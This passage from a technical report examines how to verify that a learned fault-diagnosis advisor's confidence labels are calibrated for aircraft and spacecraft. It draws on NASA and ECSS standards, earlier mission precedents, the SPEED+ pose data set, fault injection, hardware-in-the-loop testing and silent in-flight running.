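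The monitor's effect on the remaining diagnoses is easier to deal with. Engineers can run the sealed test with the monitor on, and the requirement can limit rejections so that the advisor cannot pass by withholding diagnoses.

The last objection is largely justified. A fleet with 20 confirmed faults a year would see about 12 diagnoses given with 95% confidence. Suppose the airline agrees to withdraw the advisor if three or more of these are wrong within a year. A calibrated advisor would trigger the rule by chance in only about 2% of years. If a new sensor raised the error rate to 30%, the advisor would have about a 75% chance of triggering the rule within a year, but if the error rate rose only to 9%, that chance would be about 9%.

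Lowering the trigger to two errors would catch an error rate of 9% in about 29% of years, but would also withdraw a calibrated advisor in about 12% of years. Pooling reports from several airlines would help more, if they use the same engine, software version and inspection rules. After a trigger, the airline should switch the advisor off until engineers have found the cause. Replacing "95%" with a lower figure based on three wrong diagnoses would show the crew another untested number.

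## Verifying confidence outputs for spaceflight

A spacecraft project may fly one vehicle, and its advisor might diagnose only five faults in the whole mission, whereas an airline can wait for more faults or pool its reports with other airlines. If the advisor shows 95% confidence each time and is calibrated, all five diagnoses have a 77% chance of being right. An advisor that is right only 80% of the time would still get all five right in a third of missions. Operators can't tell the two apart from flight experience, so nearly all the evidence has to come from simulations and ground tests before launch.

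Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) point out in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* that ground tests cannot fully reproduce space conditions such as radiation, gravity and dust. Testing a prototype in orbit is expensive, and a mistake there could cause a collision. A radio signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to reach Earth from Mars and about four hours from Neptune, so nobody on the ground can correct a confident wrong diagnosis during an engine burn.

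### Flight hardware that changes the number

Spacecraft computers usually have much less processing power and memory than the machines that train neural networks, so engineers often shrink a network before installing it. They may remove some of its connections (pruning) or store its numbers with fewer bits (quantisation). The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, which writes common standards for European space projects, advises testing the network again after such changes, and once more on the flight hardware.

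As with a new processor on an aircraft, those tests have to compare the model's confidence as well as the faults it names. If the flight version stores each output probability as eight bits, in steps of 1/256, the highest value below 100% is 99.6%. An original output of 99.9% becomes either 99.6%, which implies four times as many errors, or 100%, which implies none. A 0.1% probability of a fuel leak becomes zero. Engineers should therefore shrink the model first, then fit any temperature scaling or other correction to the shrunken version.

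Radiation can change stored numbers during flight when a charged particle flips a bit in memory, which is called a single-event upset. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which a simple range check on the stored parameters would catch. Smaller changes are harder to notice. Suppose the software applies a temperature of 1.22 by multiplying every raw score by 0.82. Flipping the multiplier's lowest exponent bit changes it to 1.64. The advisor still names the same faults, but when there are two candidates, a diagnosis that should appear at 92% appears at 99%.

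ECSS suggests simulating upsets by flipping bits in the model's parameters, and mentions voting systems and ensembles as protection. For the advisor, engineers could flip one random bit, run a set of test firings, restore the bit and repeat thousands of times. Here too, the comparison has to include confidence, and so does any voting between copies of the advisor in flight. Bit-flip tests measure how much harm an upset in the parameters could do, but not how often one will happen, which depends on the orbit, shielding and memory chips.

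### What NASA and European rules require

NPR 7150.2 contains NASA's mandatory software requirements. The current version, NPR 7150.2D, took effect in March 2022 and expires in March 2027, so a project starting now should expect a replacement. NASA (2022) puts software for crewed spacecraft in Class A and software for uncrewed spacecraft in Class B. Project managers must define and document acceptance criteria, but they decide what the criteria contain. The criteria could include a limit on wrong diagnoses displayed with 95% confidence.

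A companion standard, NASA-STD-8739.8, covers software assurance and safety. NASA lists revision B of it in an online handbook, which NASA (2026) describes as the agency's integrated source for both sets of requirements. The handbook is also where calibration comes up most clearly. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, one of its topics, defines uncertainty calibration as the correspondence between expressed confidence and the probability of being correct. It recommends that projects:

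- show users how confident or uncertain the software is
- set acceptance thresholds in terms of probability
- decide in advance when the software should offer several candidates, refer the case to a person or decline to answer.

These recommendations use "should", which in NPR 7150.2D means good practice and not an obligation. NASA also recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical functions unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case and risk controls. A crewed project could therefore use the handbook's definition of calibration in its own requirements, but it would still have to choose and defend a limit.

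The simulator that generates the test faults comes under a different standard, NASA-STD-7009 (revision B, 2024), which covers the credibility of models and simulations, including the uncertainty in their results. That uncertainty is separate from the advisor's calibration, but engineers can test whether it affects the calibration result. If the simulated valve current could be wrong by 5%, they can repeat the calibration test with the current 5% higher and 5% lower. If the error count at the 95% level passes in one run and fails in another, the simulator is not accurate enough to support the label.

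For crewed systems, NPR 8705.2 sets human-rating requirements. Prokop, Dorney and colleagues, in *Case Studies in Verifying Spacecraft Autonomy*, list several that NASA's Space Launch System (SLS) rocket took from revision C. The vehicle must automatically operate any function whose loss would be catastrophic, isolate and recover from faults that could be catastrophic, and let the crew abort at any point from the launch pad to orbit. These requirements concern crew survival, and even an accurate confidence percentage on a display doesn't satisfy any of them.

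The ECSS handbook offers guidelines for learned software in all but the most critical category, A. Software is in category A if its failure could be catastrophic, for example by killing someone, and nothing else would compensate. It drops to category B if hardware, an operating procedure or other software can compensate. But software that compensates for a potentially catastrophic failure is itself category A, so under the handbook it would have to be conventional. ECSS also recommends against using one learned component to compensate for another. A learned monitor would therefore be a poor safeguard for a learned advisor, even if both were well calibrated.

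ECSS discusses uncertainty in learned models, but its list of model tests does not include a calibration test. Its rule of thumb for classifiers treats an F1 score above 0.9 as very good and one below 0.8 as grounds for rejection. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults detected. It depends only on which faults the advisor names, so it can't reveal inflated confidence. The more recent *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026) includes uncertainty quantification and tests under shifted conditions among its requirements for operational use. None of the NASA or ECSS documents sets a numerical limit for calibration error.

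### What earlier missions relied on

Space agencies have verified autonomous functions for decades, but the best-documented ones are mostly conventional software. Prokop and colleagues review five:

| Function | How it decides | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SLS fault management | More than 200 algorithms that monitor and respond | Simulation, laboratory tests and analysis of over 1,600 failure scenarios |
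| Falcon 9 flight termination | Configurable rules | Hardware tests, sounding rockets and 13 flights in shadow mode |
| Orion optical navigation | Measures the apparent size and centre of the Moon or Earth | 21,322 test cases, with a final check on real images planned for Artemis I |
| DIMES, for landing Mars rovers | Tracks ground features between descent photographs | Simulations and field tests |
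| AEGIS, for choosing rocks to study | Finds rocks by image processing and ranks them with scientists' formulas | Images of Mars, a test rover and gradual activation |

Prokop and colleagues don't describe any of the five systems as learned. AEGIS, which a NASA headline called "A.I.", ranks rocks by criteria that scientists wrote, so engineers can trace a wrong choice to a particular rule. The team behind Orion's navigation software allowed no output outside its specification. A learned advisor with a calibrated 95% label can't meet that standard, because about 5% of the outputs with that label will be wrong.

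DIMES is the most useful precedent for a confidence requirement. It estimated the sideways speed of two Mars rovers during their landings in 2004, so that rockets could compensate for wind. The probability of reporting a wrong velocity had to be below 0.1%, but the probability of reporting none could be as high as 10%. A wrong estimate could ruin a landing that would otherwise have succeeded, whereas without an estimate the rover might still land safely. A fault advisor could have similar limits, one on how often it shows a confident wrong diagnosis and one on how often it shows no diagnosis.

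The flight termination system, which destroys a rocket that goes off course, had to be 99.9% reliable with 95% confidence. Demonstrating this directly would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, the same number needed to verify a 99.9% confidence label. Thirteen successful flights could rule out only failure rates above 21% per flight, so most of the evidence for the system's reliability had to come from other sources. The system also had redundant hardware and was independent of the rocket it monitored.

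Orion's team put much of its testing effort into unusual conditions. About 40% of its 5,681 test images were off-nominal, and the test software had four times as many lines as the flight software. Both practices would suit a learned component, as would the SLS team's method of judging its abort algorithms. That team compared the crew losses each algorithm would prevent with the missions it would wrongly abort.

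### Position and attitude from images

A spacecraft that approaches another to repair it or remove it from orbit must determine the other's position and orientation. Learned components can estimate both from camera images, but few close-up photographs of satellites in orbit come with accurate measurements of where the satellite was. Engineers therefore train these components mostly on synthetic images.

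Stanford University and the European Space Agency released the SPEED+ data set in 2021 to test how well training on synthetic images carries over to photographs. It has 59,960 synthetic images of a small satellite called Tango and 9,531 laboratory photographs of a half-scale model of it. Light boxes simulated the diffuse light that Earth reflects in 6,740 of the photographs, and a lamp simulated direct sunlight in the other 2,791. Networks trained only on the synthetic images generally make much larger errors on the photographs.

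Larger errors are compatible with calibration if the stated uncertainties grow just as much. The public competition that used SPEED+ ranked entries by their errors in position and attitude, so its results don't show whether this happened. The data set does make a test possible:

1. Train the network and fit any correction on synthetic images, then freeze both.
2. Run it on the two sets of photographs and report them separately.
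3. For each photograph, compare the error e, which has three components for position and three for attitude, with the covariance matrix Σ that the network states (the sizes of the expected errors and how they vary together):

   d² = eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e

4. Count how often d² is at most 12.6.

If the errors are normally distributed and the stated uncertainties are right, the 95% region for all six coordinates should contain the truth in 95% of the photographs. This combined test is much stricter than testing each coordinate separately. If all errors are 1.5 times as large as stated, a 95% interval for one coordinate contains the truth 81% of the time, but the region for all six contains it only 53% of the time. The combined figure is the appropriate one for a rendezvous that needs position and attitude to be right at the same time.

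The photographs can't be used to verify very small uncertainties, because the laboratory's own measurements have errors. For this reason, the competition treated attitude errors below 0.169° as zero, so the test couldn't verify a stated standard deviation of 0.1°. A box-shaped satellite can also look almost the same from two sides, and a single covariance matrix can't represent "one of these two attitudes", so errors near 180° should be counted separately.

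Some methods adapt the network after launch, which further complicates verification. *Robust Multi-Task Learning and Online Refinement for Spacecraft Pose Estimation across Domain Gap* (Park and D'Amico, 2022) describes a method that adjusts some of a network's parameters using unlabelled images of the target. The adjustment makes the network more certain which pixels belong to the satellite. This can improve the position and attitude estimates, but the method rewards certainty without checking whether the answer is right. A project that uses such a method would also need to test versions of the network adapted on many different image sequences.

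SPEED+ contains separate images rather than sequences from an approach, so it can't be used to test whether errors persist from frame to frame. It also includes only one satellite model, photographed in one laboratory. Good coverage on both sets of photographs would be evidence that the uncertainties stay calibrated when rendered images are replaced by real camera images, but they would still need to be tested on other satellites, on damaged surfaces and in real sunlight.

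### Judging an onboard decision from the ground

Controllers often learn what a distant spacecraft decided only after it has acted. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, by Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, describes a study of this problem at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) that used a hypothetical mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. Controllers of a conventional spacecraft usually compare its telemetry with one prediction. An autonomous spacecraft can have many acceptable outcomes, so the JPL design runs thousands of simulations, groups the results and lets controllers find the group that best matches the telemetry.

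Controllers also need to know which goals they had sent, what data the software used, what steps it took, and the spacecraft's likely state, including how uncertain that estimate is. Some of this never reaches Earth because bandwidth is limited. Castano and colleagues propose using models of the spacecraft, its surroundings and its software to fill the gaps. *Operations for Autonomy* (Verma, Ingham and colleagues, 2022) develops the approach further, with one method for continuous quantities and another for discrete ones.

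Controllers need an onboard detector's error rates to interpret its negative results. In the JPL scenario, software looks for plumes on Triton, and a negative result may mean that there was no plume, that the detection threshold was too high or that the camera had a wrong setting. Suppose controllers expect a plume in 30% of passes and a working detector finds 90% of plumes. If they consider it 5% likely that a wrong threshold has cut the detection rate to 10%, ten passes in a row without a detection should raise that probability to about 47%. Without the error rates, they couldn't calculate this and would know only that the spacecraft had detected no plumes.

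For the fault advisor, a useful record of each diagnosis would contain the full list of probabilities, the software version, a checksum of the parameters, any monitor results, and what the screen showed and when. Rough probabilities for 20 faults need only 20 bytes, but ten seconds of raw data from 14 signals, each sampled 1,000 times per second at two bytes per reading, would take 280,000 bytes. The team may therefore have to choose which raw data to send. If it requests only low-confidence cases, it will never discover confident mistakes, so some of the bandwidth should go to a random sample of high-confidence cases.

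Controllers should judge the decision against the data available on board at the time. If the software failed to detect a frozen sensor, they should count that as an error even if the diagnosis was correct.

In JPL's small user tests, Castano and colleagues asked six participants, two of them from the project team, to plan an observation and then work out why a camera reset had changed the result. The participants generally completed these tasks using mock-ups of the tools. One scientist felt that a new plan had compromised an observation because its predicted probability of success fell from nearly 100% to 70%. Since the mission was imaginary, nobody could check whether observations given 70% succeed 70% of the time. Some scientists also noted that the predictions depended on models of places people know little about.

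Verma and colleagues ran a more detailed simulation with eight scientists and operators, and report that the tools helped participants come to trust the spacecraft's autonomy. A verification study would be more informative if it included some wrong onboard decisions and counted how many the controllers found.

### Substitutes for missing flight data

Fault injection can supply the many test cases that flights can't. Engineers introduce a fault, such as a sticking valve or a frozen sensor, in a simulator or on a test bench and record the advisor's diagnosis and confidence. With enough independent cases, this can verify a 95% label for the injected faults, to the extent that the simulator or bench is realistic. It can't show how common each fault will be in flight, or how the advisor will respond to a fault nobody thought to inject. If such faults make up 2% of the diagnoses shown at 95% confidence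 and the advisor gets them all wrong, these errors use up almost all the tolerance in the sample requirement.

NASA also warns that a model trained on simulated data adds its own approximations to the simulator's. Injecting faults with a separately written simulator would expose some of the mistakes the model shares with the simulator it was trained on.

Hardware-in-the-loop runs connect real equipment, such as the flight computer and valve electronics, to a simulation of the rest of the vehicle. They can show that the advisor produces the same confidence on the flight computer as in development, and does so in time for the crew to use it. Lin and Logsdon, in *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, caution that evidence about a model doesn't automatically extend to the whole autonomous system, and these runs cover more of that system than a test of the network alone. Hardware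 runs can't reproduce weightlessness or years of wear, and they are slow because the equipment runs in real time. On one test rig, 1,250 runs take nearly nine days at ten minutes each, or 104 days at two hours each. A sensible compromise is to repeat a few hundred simulated cases on the hardware and investigate any difference in confidence.

Before the crew sees the advisor's output, the advisor can run silently in flight, as the Falcon 9 termination system did. It receives live telemetry and records what it would have displayed, but nobody acts on it. Engineers decide what was wrong with the vehicle before they open the record. Silent running is good at finding false diagnoses on healthy equipment because nothing will be wrong most of the time. If the advisor makes no false diagnoses in 200 days, and days are roughly independent, the project can be 95% confident that the rate of false diagnoses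 is below one in 67 days.

Silent running will provide little evidence about accuracy on real faults, because there may be only one or two, and none about how a crew responds. It also can't be used for an event that happens once, such as a landing, unless an earlier mission carries the software. The AEGIS team had an earlier mission, because its software succeeded on the rover Opportunity before Curiosity used it. The team also activated the software in stages, letting it do a few more steps each time. An advisor could likewise send its diagnoses only to the ground at first, then show them to the crew after a fault is over, and show them during faults only if it has met criteria written before launch.

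When test evidence is limited, the display can show a less precise confidence label. Suppose a project has 40 independent hardware tests in its top confidence category and the advisor was right in 38. Those results support an error rate below about 15%, which is far from enough to justify a 95% label. The display could instead show "probable", and crew training could explain that the advisor was right in 38 of 40 tests in this category. Coarser categories give each label more test cases, but the crew can't see which diagnoses within a category are weaker.

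Stating the test record also prepares the crew for mistakes. According to Hobbs and colleagues, people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect and to lose trust quickly when it errs. If further tests bring the record to 95 correct out of 100, the upper limit on the error rate falls from 15% to about 10%, and the project can update the crew training without changing the software.
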